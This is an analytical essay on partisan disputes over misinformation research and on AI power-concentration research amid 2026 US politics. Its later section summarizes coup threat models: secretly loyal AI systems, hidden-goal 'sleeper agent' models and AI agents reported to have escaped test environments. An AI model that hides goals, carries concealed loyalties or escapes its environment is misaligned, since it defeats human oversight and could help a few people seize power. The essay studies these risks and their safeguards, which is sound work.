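Republican critics accused the researchers of bias as well as censorship. The accusation of bias combines the claims that the researchers lean left, use loose concepts, rely on slanted sources, and exaggerate the harm. The evidence supports some of these claims much better than others. The researchers do lean left, and some of their concepts and data are poor. But one much-disputed finding, that conservatives on Twitter shared more low-quality news than liberals, holds even when people from both parties judge which news is low-quality.

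### What the researchers' politics show

Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023) asked 150 academics who study misinformation to describe their politics (*Demographics appendix for “A survey of expert views on misinformation”*).

| Self-described politics | Experts |
|---|---|
| Very left-wing | 21 |
| Fairly left-wing | 62 |
| Slightly left of center | 43 |
| Center | 15 |
| Slightly right of center | 7 |
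| Fairly or very right-wing | 0 |

Of the 150 scholars surveyed, 126 (84 percent) were on the left. The sample was not random, because the survey team wrote to scholars it had found through Google Scholar, two academic meetings and a French network of experts, and asked them to recommend others. Only 43 of the 150 came from the United States, and "slightly left of center" may mean something different in other countries. The survey therefore can't show how American researchers vote. Still, the majority was so large that a better sample would probably also lean left.

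Some people on the right see this as a problem to fix rather than a reason to end the research. The R Street Institute's *It's Time to Define Misinformation and Disinformation* suggests R Street may be one of the only right-leaning institutions studying the subject. It recommends surveying more right-of-center scholars and including their views.

A scholar's politics cannot show that a particular finding is wrong. A left-leaning researcher can honestly report whether somebody dumped ballots in California. Politics is more likely to influence which rumors scholars study and which borderline cases they call misleading. Colleagues who review the work may also miss an error if they share the assumption behind it.

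Politics probably matters most when researchers recommend policies. In the same survey, 80 percent of the experts favored content moderation, 73 percent favored banning prominent people from platforms for sharing misinformation, and 63 percent favored removing misinformation. These answers depend partly on how much a person values free speech, which data can't settle. The experts' views were closer to those of Democratic voters, who were much more likely than Republicans to want companies to restrict false information, according to Pew's polls.

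### How loose is "misinformation"?

The experts mostly agreed that conspiracy theories and pseudoscience are misinformation and that satire is not. They agreed much less about slanted or exaggerated news, according to the main article on the survey, *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and colleagues, 2023). The table shows what percentage of experts in two disciplines would count each kind of content as misinformation.

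| Content | Psychologists | Political scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 72 | 36 |
| Hyperpartisan headlines | 64 | 23 |
| Clickbait headlines | 54 | 22 |

The groups are small, with 39 psychologists and 22 political scientists, but the differences are large. Two scholars studying the same Facebook feed could reach very different estimates of how much misinformation it contained, even if they agreed about every fact.

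A loose definition does not favor either party by itself. But a scholar deciding whether an accurate but one-sided story about immigration is misleading may notice the slant more easily when the story comes from the other side. In a field with so few conservatives, such errors would not cancel out.

Some of the sharpest criticism of the concept comes from inside the field. *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects* (Hodel and West, 2025) proposes that scholars who want to understand problems such as polarization and vaccine refusal should study disagreement instead. Jevin West co-founded the University of Washington center that took part in the 2020 partnership.

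They argue that it is hard to decide what misleads people. The answer depends on the context and the reader, so a researcher has to make a judgement. "Misinformation" is also a negative word, so a researcher who applies it takes a side in the dispute under study. The concept also explains less than it seems to, because people who have never read a false claim about a vaccine may still refuse it if they distrust the government that recommends it.

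Hodel and West define disagreement as at least two people holding conflicting attitudes toward the same claim. It is stronger when their views are further apart, they are more confident, and more people are involved. A researcher can study disagreement without deciding who is right. Similarly, a platform could find vaccine posts that conflict and add a note saying that everyone wants to save lives, instead of labeling some of the posts as false.

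Hodel and West also apply the idea to the finding that Republicans are more susceptible to misinformation. Republicans disagree with scientists more often than Democrats do, so they will more often be judged wrong when scientists set the standard. If people with more Republican assumptions did the judging, Hodel and West write, "Democrats could be perceived as more susceptible to misinformation". They say that strong evidence often supports one side, and they do not conclude that truth is relative. But they concede much of what conservative critics have said about who gets to judge what is true.

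Hodel and West's own measurements are less convincing than their criticism. They ran software that detects negative language on about 1,000 letters to the editor of the *New York Times* for each year from 1950 to 2022, and found an increase since 2006. This is an imperfect measure of disagreement, because the software can count a letter mourning earthquake victims and miss a polite letter that disagrees completely. The newspaper's editors also choose which letters to print. Hodel and West call the method a rough estimate.

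Studying disagreement also cannot replace checking facts. If a post gives the wrong date for an election, a county clerk needs to know that the date is wrong, no matter how many people disagree about it.

### One man's ratings in hundreds of papers

Nobody can check millions of posts one at a time, so many scholars judge the websites that posts link to. They use a list of accuracy ratings for news sites and count the links to sites with low ratings, so their results can be only as reliable as those ratings.

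One popular list comes from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates roughly 10,000 news sources. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) found the site's name in 372 of 10,642 papers linked by citations. Of the papers they could obtain in full that contained the word "misinformation", 7.4 percent mentioned the site. These numbers probably understate its influence, because some scholars use combined lists that include its ratings. Eight of the 32 most-cited papers that mentioned the site were about developing ways to detect misinformation, so its judgements can also end up in software.

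According to the site, one man, Dave Van Zandt, owns it and makes all the final decisions. It says he is not a journalist and that his method "is not a tested scientific method". Many papers still call the site an independent fact-checking organization. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues found no paper that described it as one person's opinions or examined its method closely enough to justify using it.

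The method has problems. An outlet's economic views, on a scale from communism to unregulated capitalism, determine 35 percent of its left-right score, and the site does not explain why it chose that weight. A newspaper that praised Mussolini's state-directed economy could therefore score near the center. A tenth of the score for factual accuracy depends on whether the outlet is one-sided, so a centrist outlet gets credit for accuracy just for being balanced. The site introduced its detailed scoring rules only in 2025, after most of the papers had appeared.

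This is good evidence of careless research, but it does not show bias against conservatives. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues criticize the site from the left, arguing that it repeats a decades-old conservative campaign against the "liberal media" by placing mainstream outlets left of center. A conservative could respond that the same arbitrary rules produce the low accuracy ratings of right-wing sites.

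The mistake may also have changed fewer results than the title of their paper suggests. Earlier research found that the site's ratings closely match those of NewsGuard and a similar service, Ad Fontes, so a scholar who switched lists would probably get similar answers. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues think the services agree because they share conventional assumptions about politics, but the services could also have noticed the same errors in the same outlets. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need judges whose politics are known to differ, because comparing the lists shows only that they agree.

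### Which statements fact-checkers choose

Other studies rely on fact-checkers' verdicts on particular statements. Even if every verdict is correct, fact-checkers could mislead by checking one party's weakest claims and ignoring the other's.

In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) searched 35,014 statements for the names of 3,703 politicians. The American fact-checking organizations PolitiFact and Snopes had rated the statements between 2008 and 2023. The odds that a statement mainly mentioned Democrats were 88 percent higher for false statements than for true ones, while the odds that it mainly mentioned Republicans were 27 percent lower.

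A false statement that mentions a Democrat is often an attack on that Democrat, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the fact-checkers were harder on Democrats. The study therefore looked for words associated with anger, contempt and disgust. It counted a statement containing such words as pro-Republican if it mainly mentioned Democrats, and as pro-Democratic if it mainly mentioned Republicans. By this measure, the false statements leaned slightly toward Republicans and the true ones slightly toward Democrats. The measure is crude, since a sentence in which Joe Biden condemns an attack could count as pro-Republican.

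Chuai and colleagues say the pattern does not prove bias. Fact-checkers may look harder at the right, or people on the right may produce more false claims that spread widely enough to deserve a check. Researchers would need a representative sample of all false claims in circulation to separate the two explanations, and nobody has one.

Some evidence suggests that PolitiFact's verdicts are not arbitrary. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, used them to score politicians and other public figures. Twitter users who followed people with worse scores also shared news from lower-quality outlets, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people also rated those outlets as worse.

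### Who shared low-quality news

Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute, David Rand of MIT and three colleagues used the same kind of balanced group to study whether Twitter had treated conservatives unfairly. Their study appeared in *Nature* in October 2024, and Mosleh (2024) describes the method in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*.

The team identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. From these it drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. The researchers recorded which news sites these people had linked to in the month before the election. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

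To compare what the two groups had shared, the team chose the 20 mainstream, 20 hyperpartisan and 20 fake news sites with the most traffic. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy the sites were. Because conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the sites too. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. MIT Sloan, Rand's business school, reported that conservatives had shared more low-quality news even according to the ratings of Republican laypeople alone.

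The researchers found a similar pattern in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries. Some of these datasets measured whether people believed or shared particular false claims about COVID-19, so the result does not depend entirely on ratings of websites.

The study's main strength is that it used lay raters. If left-leaning experts had marked down conservative sites because of their politics, Republican raters should have rated those sites higher, but any difference was too small to change the result. Reason, a libertarian magazine, wrote that the study cast doubt on JD Vance's assumption that political bias explained why platforms treated the two sides differently.

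The choice of which sites to rate could still be slanted, even with balanced raters, because someone had already sorted the sites into mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake before the laypeople saw them. Raters may also distrust a site because they have never heard of it. Counting links to low-quality sites doesn't measure how many falsehoods people shared, since those sites publish some true stories and good sites publish some false ones. Rand also noted that politically active Twitter users do not represent Americans in general, and that the main sample covered only one period.

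### Why a lopsided ratio proves so little

The suspension figures can show that one group lost more accounts than another, but not that the platform was politically biased, because a neutral rule can also produce unequal suspensions. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 users in Group A share links to false stories, compared with 10 of the 1,000 users in Group B. If the platform suspends everyone who shares such a link, regardless of their politics, Group A loses four times as many accounts as Group B.

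But the platform could also reach those numbers unfairly. Suppose 40 people in each group share false links, and the platform looks for them with a list of banned sites. If the list includes all the false sites popular in Group A but few of those popular in Group B, the platform might catch 40 people in Group A and 10 in Group B. A mixture of different behavior and a slanted list would also produce the same numbers.

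| Situation | Group A: shared false links | Group A: suspended | Group B: shared false links | Group B: suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different behavior, neutral list | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Same behavior, slanted list | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Some of each | 40 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The platform suspends the same people in all three situations. The situations differ only in how many people in Group B shared false links and kept their accounts, and a record of suspensions does not include those people. A conservative therefore can't prove bias by citing the four-to-one ratio, and a platform can't prove fairness by citing its written rules.

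To tell the situations apart, a researcher would need a random sample of posts from both groups, including posts that no list had caught. People from both parties would then judge the claims without knowing who posted them or which site they came from. If the platform suspended the same share of people who posted falsehoods in each group, its rule would look neutral. In the second row of the table, it suspends all of them in Group A but only a quarter in Group B. The researcher would also have to count people who lost their accounts without sharing anything false, because a list can be unfair if it includes accurate sites that one group likes.

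Mosleh's study provides part of this evidence, since it measured behavior separately from suspensions and used a politically balanced group of raters. The raters did not judge a random sample of claims, and Twitter also suspended accounts for spam, threats and other reasons. The study offers a good alternative explanation for the gap in suspensions, but it does not rule out some bias, a limit acknowledged in the Mosleh release.

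Researchers have sometimes gone beyond that conclusion in public. In 2025, the FTC asked for comments on how platforms restrict users because of their speech or affiliations. One reply in Tech Policy Press' *Scientists respond to FTC inquiry into tech censorship* states that any higher rate of moderation for conservatives is "largely because they behave differently online". That may be right, but it is a stronger claim than saying the ratio is not evidence of bias.

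### What users of both parties flagged on X

A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used Community Notes instead of fact-checkers or lists of websites. In this system, X users write short notes correcting other people's posts, and X shows a note publicly only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Elon Musk preferred this system to professional fact-checking, which he considered biased against Republicans.

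The researchers examined 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They estimated each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed. Posts by Republicans attracted 60 percent of the proposed notes but 70 percent of the notes that users from different sides rated as helpful. Republicans' posts received 13,658 such notes, 2.3 times the 5,911 on Democrats' posts. The imbalance was largest on health, where Republicans wrote 82 percent of the posts with helpful notes.

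Republicans received more notes, but probably not because they posted more, since Democrats had posted more in a random sample of 474,394 posts. It also seems unlikely that the difference arose because most note writers were Democrats looking for Republican errors. If it had, the requirement for agreement across political lines should have reduced the imbalance, but the imbalance grew.

This is the best evidence so far that the difference in sharing is not just a product of left-leaning judges. The posts are still not a random sample, because users choose which ones to write notes about. The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers identify Republicans, and it fell to 1.7 to 1 when they used only one of their methods. The difference between 2.3 and the earlier 4.4 is not a measure of bias, because the two studies cover different years and one counts posts while the other counts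 suspended accounts.

Renault and colleagues also undercut Hodel and West's suggestion that Republicans might look no worse than Democrats if different people did the judging. At least on X, the gap remained even when Republicans had a say in the judging. But Hodel and West's point still applies to subjects on which the two sides can't agree, because notes on those subjects rarely get enough agreement to be counted.

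### Did researchers exaggerate the harm?

Estimates of how common misinformation is depend on how it is defined. A 2020 paper in *Science Advances* found that false stories presented as news accounted for only 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet, according to an article published by the Pulitzer Center. In the same article, the researcher Jon Roozenbeek said that if you define misinformation as fabricated news, "you don't really see it very much".

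That number is useful evidence against the claim that fake news sites have taken over American politics, but it covers only fabricated news stories. It leaves out a president's televised claim that an election was stolen, and an accurate headline that gives readers the wrong idea about vaccines. Fabricated stories were rare, but most people may still have often heard false political claims.

An average can also hide a few people who see a lot of misinformation. Chuai and colleagues summarize research that found exposure to falsehoods concentrated in narrow fringe groups. This makes it harder to argue that misinformation has changed the views of the whole country. But small groups can still do serious damage, and a few thousand people were enough to overrun the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

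On the other side, Chuai and colleagues cite research that links online misinformation to reluctance or refusal to get the first COVID-19 vaccines, and they conclude that fighting misinformation is justified. But this link does not show that misinformation caused either one, because people who already distrust vaccines are more likely to seek out and share stories that agree with them. Hodel and West similarly argue that scholars often treat misinformation as the cause of problems that have many causes.

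Not all the experts in the 2023 survey took the alarming view. Seventy-nine percent thought social media had made the problem worse, but only 32 percent thought belief in misinformation and conspiracy theories was higher than ten years earlier. Fewer than half thought that survey respondents who say they believe a false claim are sincere. Hodel and West say there is no reliable way to measure whether misinformation has increased. Even so, the World Economic Forum named misinformation one of the top risks of 2024.

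The experts' answers about the 2016 election are the best test of whether politics influenced their view of the harm misinformation does. The claim that misinformation decided the result suits Democrats, because it makes Trump's victory look less legitimate. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, 40 percent of the experts agreed that misinformation had played a decisive role, and 39 percent disagreed. Among psychologists, 54 percent agreed. Among political scientists, who are more likely to study how people vote, only 14 percent agreed and 73 percent disagreed.

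The field split too evenly to have simply been repeating what Democrats wanted to hear. But many of its members accepted a dramatic claim that most of its political scientists rejected. Some may have accepted it for political reasons. Psychologists may also have given more weight than political scientists did to experiments in which a false story changes what a person believes, but those experiments do not show that such stories changed the result in a state.

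### What happened after *Nature* endorsed Biden

Evidence that a study is fair does little to persuade readers who distrust its publisher. *Nature*, which published Mosleh's study, endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Some Trump supporters might dismiss the study for that reason alone, no matter who rated the websites.

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, ran an online experiment with 4,260 American adults to test how the endorsement affected trust. The experiment ran in July and August 2021, when the Delta variant was spreading. A random half of the participants read a summary of *Nature*'s endorsement, with a screenshot and a link, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then asked both groups how well informed and how unbiased they thought *Nature* was, and offered them articles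 from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new variants. The main analysis covered the 3,885 people who preferred either Trump or Biden.

| Measure | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | Fell by 0.85 standard deviations | Rose by 0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | Fell by 0.63 | No clear change |
| Trust that American scientists are well informed | Fell by 0.13 | No clear change |
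| Trust that American scientists are unbiased | Fell by 0.16 | No clear change |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and a fall of 0.85 is large for such a short message. Among Trump supporters who had read about the new design, 37 percent asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines. Reading about the endorsement also reduced that share by 14 percentage points.

*Nature* gained almost nothing in return. Biden supporters trusted it slightly more on one measure, but they were no more likely to ask for its article. The message also had no clear effect on either group's views of Biden and Trump, even on the pandemic and science, which *Nature* had emphasized.

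Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that *Nature* had made one. This suggests that Trump supporters were learning something new about the journal and not just reacting to Biden's name. A journal that people already regard as partisan may therefore have less trust to lose.

The experiment measured reactions immediately after people read the message, so it cannot show how long the distrust lasted or how many Trump supporters had heard of the endorsement outside the experiment. A less famous journal's endorsement might also have a smaller effect on trust in scientists generally. Zhang contrasts the result with an earlier experiment in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. Endorsing a candidate may damage credibility much more than recommending a policy,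 but Zhang did not test whether *Nature* could have kept the trust of Trump's supporters by criticizing his handling of the pandemic without endorsing his opponent.

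## AI power-concentration research meets party politics

AI power-concentration research has not yet gone through a fight like the one over disinformation research. Only a few organizations work on it, and they mostly study things that have not happened. But its warnings concern presidents and company heads, and it shares donors and staff with the wider field of AI safety. In September 2026, senior Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good and that funds much of AI safety work.

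### How a few people could take power

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the threat in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought, a small research nonprofit. Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do the same jobs better than the best human experts, a leader would need far fewer willing people.

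One danger is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. Suppose a country in a tense standoff with a rival replaces soldiers with robots, and the head of state, as commander in chief, insists that the robots follow his or her orders. Engineers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. This could happen even if the leader had no plan for a coup when the country bought the robots.

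Loyalty could also be hidden. The head of an AI company might replace its engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, until one controlled military equipment. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. These experiments make the idea more plausible, but they don't show that a loyalty could survive many generations and repeated outside tests.

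Finally, a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Once AI can do AI research, the leading company might pull far ahead of its rivals. An executive or official could then restrict access to the newest systems on security grounds and use them to design weapons, break into military computers or plan a takeover. The plotters might not have to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could be kept from intervening.

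In all these scenarios people take power, whereas the more familiar fear is that AI will escape human control. The danger Forethought describes remains even if engineers learn to make AI do exactly what its owners want.

Power could also concentrate slowly, without a coup. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, which Hadshar commented on in draft, includes economic routes and "epistemic" ones, meaning control over facts and knowledge. If AI replaces much human labor, income could shift from workers to the few companies that own the systems, and governments that depend on those companies would find them hard to regulate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. If people also came to rely on a few AI systems for information,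 whoever controlled those systems could influence what the public knew and make abuses harder to notice or debate.

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme only if it severely disempowers most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A very rich company or an overbearing president does not meet that definition.

Forethought's proposed safeguards are mostly checks and balances. AI companies would train their systems to follow the law, inspect them for hidden loyalties, let independent groups test them, and build security that even senior executives could not bypass. They would also share their most capable systems with several independent bodies. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, keep government AI from serving partisan interests, and make sure no one person directed enough military systems to stage a coup. Forethought concedes that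 a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but expects some, such as limits built into the software, to be harder for a leader to remove alone.

### Why the subject is exposed

Forethought considers the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to stage such a coup. One of its examples is a popular president who deploys AI throughout the executive branch, demands that it put presidential directives first, and continues despite resignations. The example names nobody, but Forethought published it three months into Trump's second term, and readers of either party could easily take it to be about him. Any warning about heads of state will seem aimed at the party that holds the White House.

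The predictions are also hard to check. Officials can check a claim about a finished election against the paper ballots, but nobody can do the same for a coup that may never happen. Forethought wrote in 2025 that all its scenarios required AI far more capable than the systems of the time. Since then, AI agents have escaped test environments and hacked other companies, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). That makes the claims about cyberattacks easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that anyone could make a whole workforce loyal to one person. And if the safeguards work, no coup will take place, so skeptics could say there was never any danger. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on the researchers' judgement, which they are less likely to do if they distrust the researchers' politics.

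Much of the money and many of the people in this research come from the effective altruism movement. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative guide to nonprofits, the largest funder associated with the movement is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major Democratic donor, backs it. In its *2025 Fundraiser*, the institute Forethought asked for $3.9 million to pay for an expanded budget until June 2027. It said Coefficient Giving and another funder, Longview, had endorsed it and were recommending it to donors in their networks. The endorsements don't prove that Moskovitz's money paid for Forethought's research on coups, but an institute of this size would probably struggle if both funders changed their minds. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, was also working at Forethought when it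 published its report on coups.

In a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum, 70 percent of effective altruists placed themselves on the left (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Most were also male and white, and their average age was 32. Altay and colleagues found a higher share on the left, 84 percent, among the misinformation scholars they surveyed, though the two surveys reached very different groups of people. As in misinformation research, politics is most likely to affect which examples researchers choose, such as which leaders they imagine abusing AI.

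### The September 2026 campaign

The officials were responding to the heads of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had said after the hacking incidents that AI development should slow down. Trump rejected the idea. On September 14 he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over", and called the fear a hoax. He repeated the charge on social media, where he compared the fear to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

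Trump's officials then attributed the hoax to the effective altruism movement. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's research, told Fox News that calls for AI safety grew out of a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still his adviser, described groups linked to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules harmful to American competitiveness.

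Sacks's phrase closely resembles the "censorship-industrial complex" of the Twitter Files. He was already making this argument the previous November, when Fortune (2025) reported on his complaints about "propaganda money", most of it from effective altruists.

Conservative news outlets focused on who was paying. On September 15, Fox News published Mizell (2026), *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, which reported that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI. Critics accused Moskovitz's network of fueling a coordinated campaign. Two days later, the Washington Examiner published Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

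Parts of the funding story are true. Groups linked to effective altruism have paid for AI safety work for years, and Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Scribner noted that Time magazine had found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But shared funding does not prove that a group's conclusions were bought, or that one donor coordinated the warnings. Elon Musk also called for a slowdown in September, which would be hard to explain by Moskovitz's grants.

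### How organized was it?

Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the posts as a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported on a memo they had obtained that had begun circulating in the White House. In it, a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The mention of shrimp refers to the movement's interest in animal welfare.

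The memo also named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network. Her husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. But both Amodeis have said they are not effective altruists, and MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, are usually credited with founding the movement. People close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei's politics and his focus on safety made him an easy target.

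Officials had been attacking the movement for a week before the memo appeared, so it could not have started the campaign. It does show that at least one Trump adviser was trying to turn scattered remarks into a shared message.

In November Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid, over more than a year, to promote articles favorable to the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". One post was labeled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, so it has an interest in exposing such deals. Model Republic's findings do not show that the officials' own posts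 in September were part of a paid campaign.

### The officials' reasons

The administration mainly argues that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the country that cares less about safety could end up with the most powerful AI. People who take AI risk seriously can hold this view too, and Forethought expects competition between countries to push armies into using AI before it is safe. Forlini also reported that officials feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market, which AI companies had lifted.

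In an October letter to Amodei, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, argued that Anthropic was contradicting itself by preparing to sell shares to the public while warning that its technology might lead to human extinction. He urged Amodei to talk more about AI's benefits and wrote that dealing with the risks of advanced AI did not require a pause. 李 summarizes the letter in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

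None of this required an attack on effective altruism, a charity movement, but the attack may have appealed to officials because the movement is easier to caricature than the heads of the largest American AI companies. It has few members and unusual causes, and its best-known donor was once Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. Even an ally, Coefficient Giving's Berger, admitted that the movement's name has "a lot of baggage at this point", according to The Next Web.

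### Criticism from Democrats

Effective altruism has Democratic critics too. One Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous" and dismissed its claims about AI safety. The donor had invested in an AI company, and so had a financial reason to oppose regulation.

Critics also complain that the movement's donors made fortunes in America but neglect the democratic institutions that made those fortunes possible. Berger answered that Coefficient Giving does fund work in the United States, but that other donors already support such causes comparatively well. That answer makes it harder to argue that the same donors should pay for protecting democracy from AI.

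The movement's links to AI companies also invite suspicion on the left. Many Democrats fear that large technology companies write their own rules, and effective altruists have funded one leading AI company and helped staff another. The Washington Examiner cited Anthropic's ties to the movement to argue that warnings about AI were not independent. A left-wing critic of corporate power could make nearly the same argument from the same facts.

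### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Defense Department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused early in 2026 to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose, and it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

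This dispute comes closer than any other in 2026 to the subject of power-concentration research. Stead and Hobbs call it a "warning shot". Forethought had warned specifically about autonomous weapons that obey one leader, and had recommended that companies put rules against helping with coups into their contracts with governments. Those rules are a weaker safeguard than they look if a government can punish a company for insisting on limits.

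But the Pentagon's side can also appeal to fears of concentrated power. The military answers to a president and Congress chosen by voters, while Amodei is unelected. If the head of one company can decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, that is a kind of power Forethought also worries about. A researcher who cites the dispute only as a warning about Trump leaves out half of the threat described in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

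### What the critics have not attacked

The September attacks targeted AI safety in general. Trump mocked the idea that robots would take over, Sacks objected to regulation, and the memo listed veganism, abortion and rights for "digital minds". None of the quoted officials disputed that a president or an executive could use AI to seize power. The reporting on the campaign does not mention Forethought's coup report.

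Someone who agrees with Trump that robots will not take over could still worry that a person who controls them might. Conservatives who distrust Silicon Valley might find a warning about AI executives more persuasive than one about extinction. Many of the safeguards would also limit a Democratic president.

Still, critics can discredit the work without engaging with it. A political opponent who has learned to look at funding will find the same names behind research on coups as behind research on extinction. Researchers may also attract criticism if they study how AI spreads false beliefs. Stead and Hobbs include both disinformation and censorship among the ways to control what people know. A scholar who measures only disinformation would soon face the objections that critics have raised against the misinformation field.

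### Not yet a party issue

Most Americans do not share Trump's view that the danger is a hoax. In a Politico poll that Forlini cited, 63 percent believed that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That figure does not show how far apart the parties are, but neither party has the support of 63 percent of Americans, so the worry must extend beyond one party's voters. Forlini also thought that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign against effective altruism began, although the hacking incidents could explain that equally well.

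Some of Trump's strongest supporters want more control over AI than he does. More than 60 people loyal to him, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the group Humans First. They asked him to examine and approve the most powerful new models before companies release them, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Wallstreetcn reported that Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, who disagree on most subjects, both supported slowing AI down.

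Even the administration considered strict rules. In an October letter, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal used press reports to describe how its plan changed during May and June. The first draft, from the Office of the National Cyber Director, required a 60-day government review of advanced models, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and would have let the government block a model it considered too dangerous. After executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, officials made the plan voluntary. They later cut a planned 90-day testing period to 30 days, after Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly complained to Trump.

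If this account is right, Trump's staff proposed tougher rules than some companies wanted, and Anthropic was one of the companies that resisted. Neither would fit the story of a Democratic donor imposing regulation on a reluctant industry.

The signs of agreement are weaker than they first appear, though. In August, 51 House Democrats signed the two letters demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the Humans First letter came from Trump loyalists. People in both parties want oversight, but in these cases they asked for it separately. 李's article concludes that the dispute is not simply partisan, but it also describes Democrats as increasingly concerned about company influence and weak regulation, and Trump's side as more worried about losing ground to alarmism.

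Cooperation across party lines can also draw criticism, and adding conservative signatures will not satisfy critics who think donors chose the signatories. Effective altruists had a part in the origins of Humans First, and some Trump allies suspected that it was "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy donors disguised as a popular movement. A critic in the Washington Examiner accused such efforts of hiring "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while leaving Democrats in control of the money and policies.

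### Investigations and subpoenas

Federal investigations of nonprofits have multiplied, but the publicly named targets mostly work in other fields. The cases below come from a tracker by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law and its American affiliate (ICNL 2025, updated October 2026), a July letter from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), a September letter from members of the Senate Finance Committee (2026), and Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026).

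| Action | Publicly named targets | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least eight congressional subpoenas to nonprofits since January 2025 | Groups allegedly backed by Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China; the Southern Poverty Law Center; an environmental group; two universities; others | ICNL |
| Request by six House members for a Justice Department investigation of foreign influence on AI policy | Singham's network and the Party for Socialism and Liberation | Office of Rep. Gooden |
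| Reported Treasury review of groups' tax-exempt status | Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center, the Council on American-Islamic Relations and others | Senate Finance Committee |
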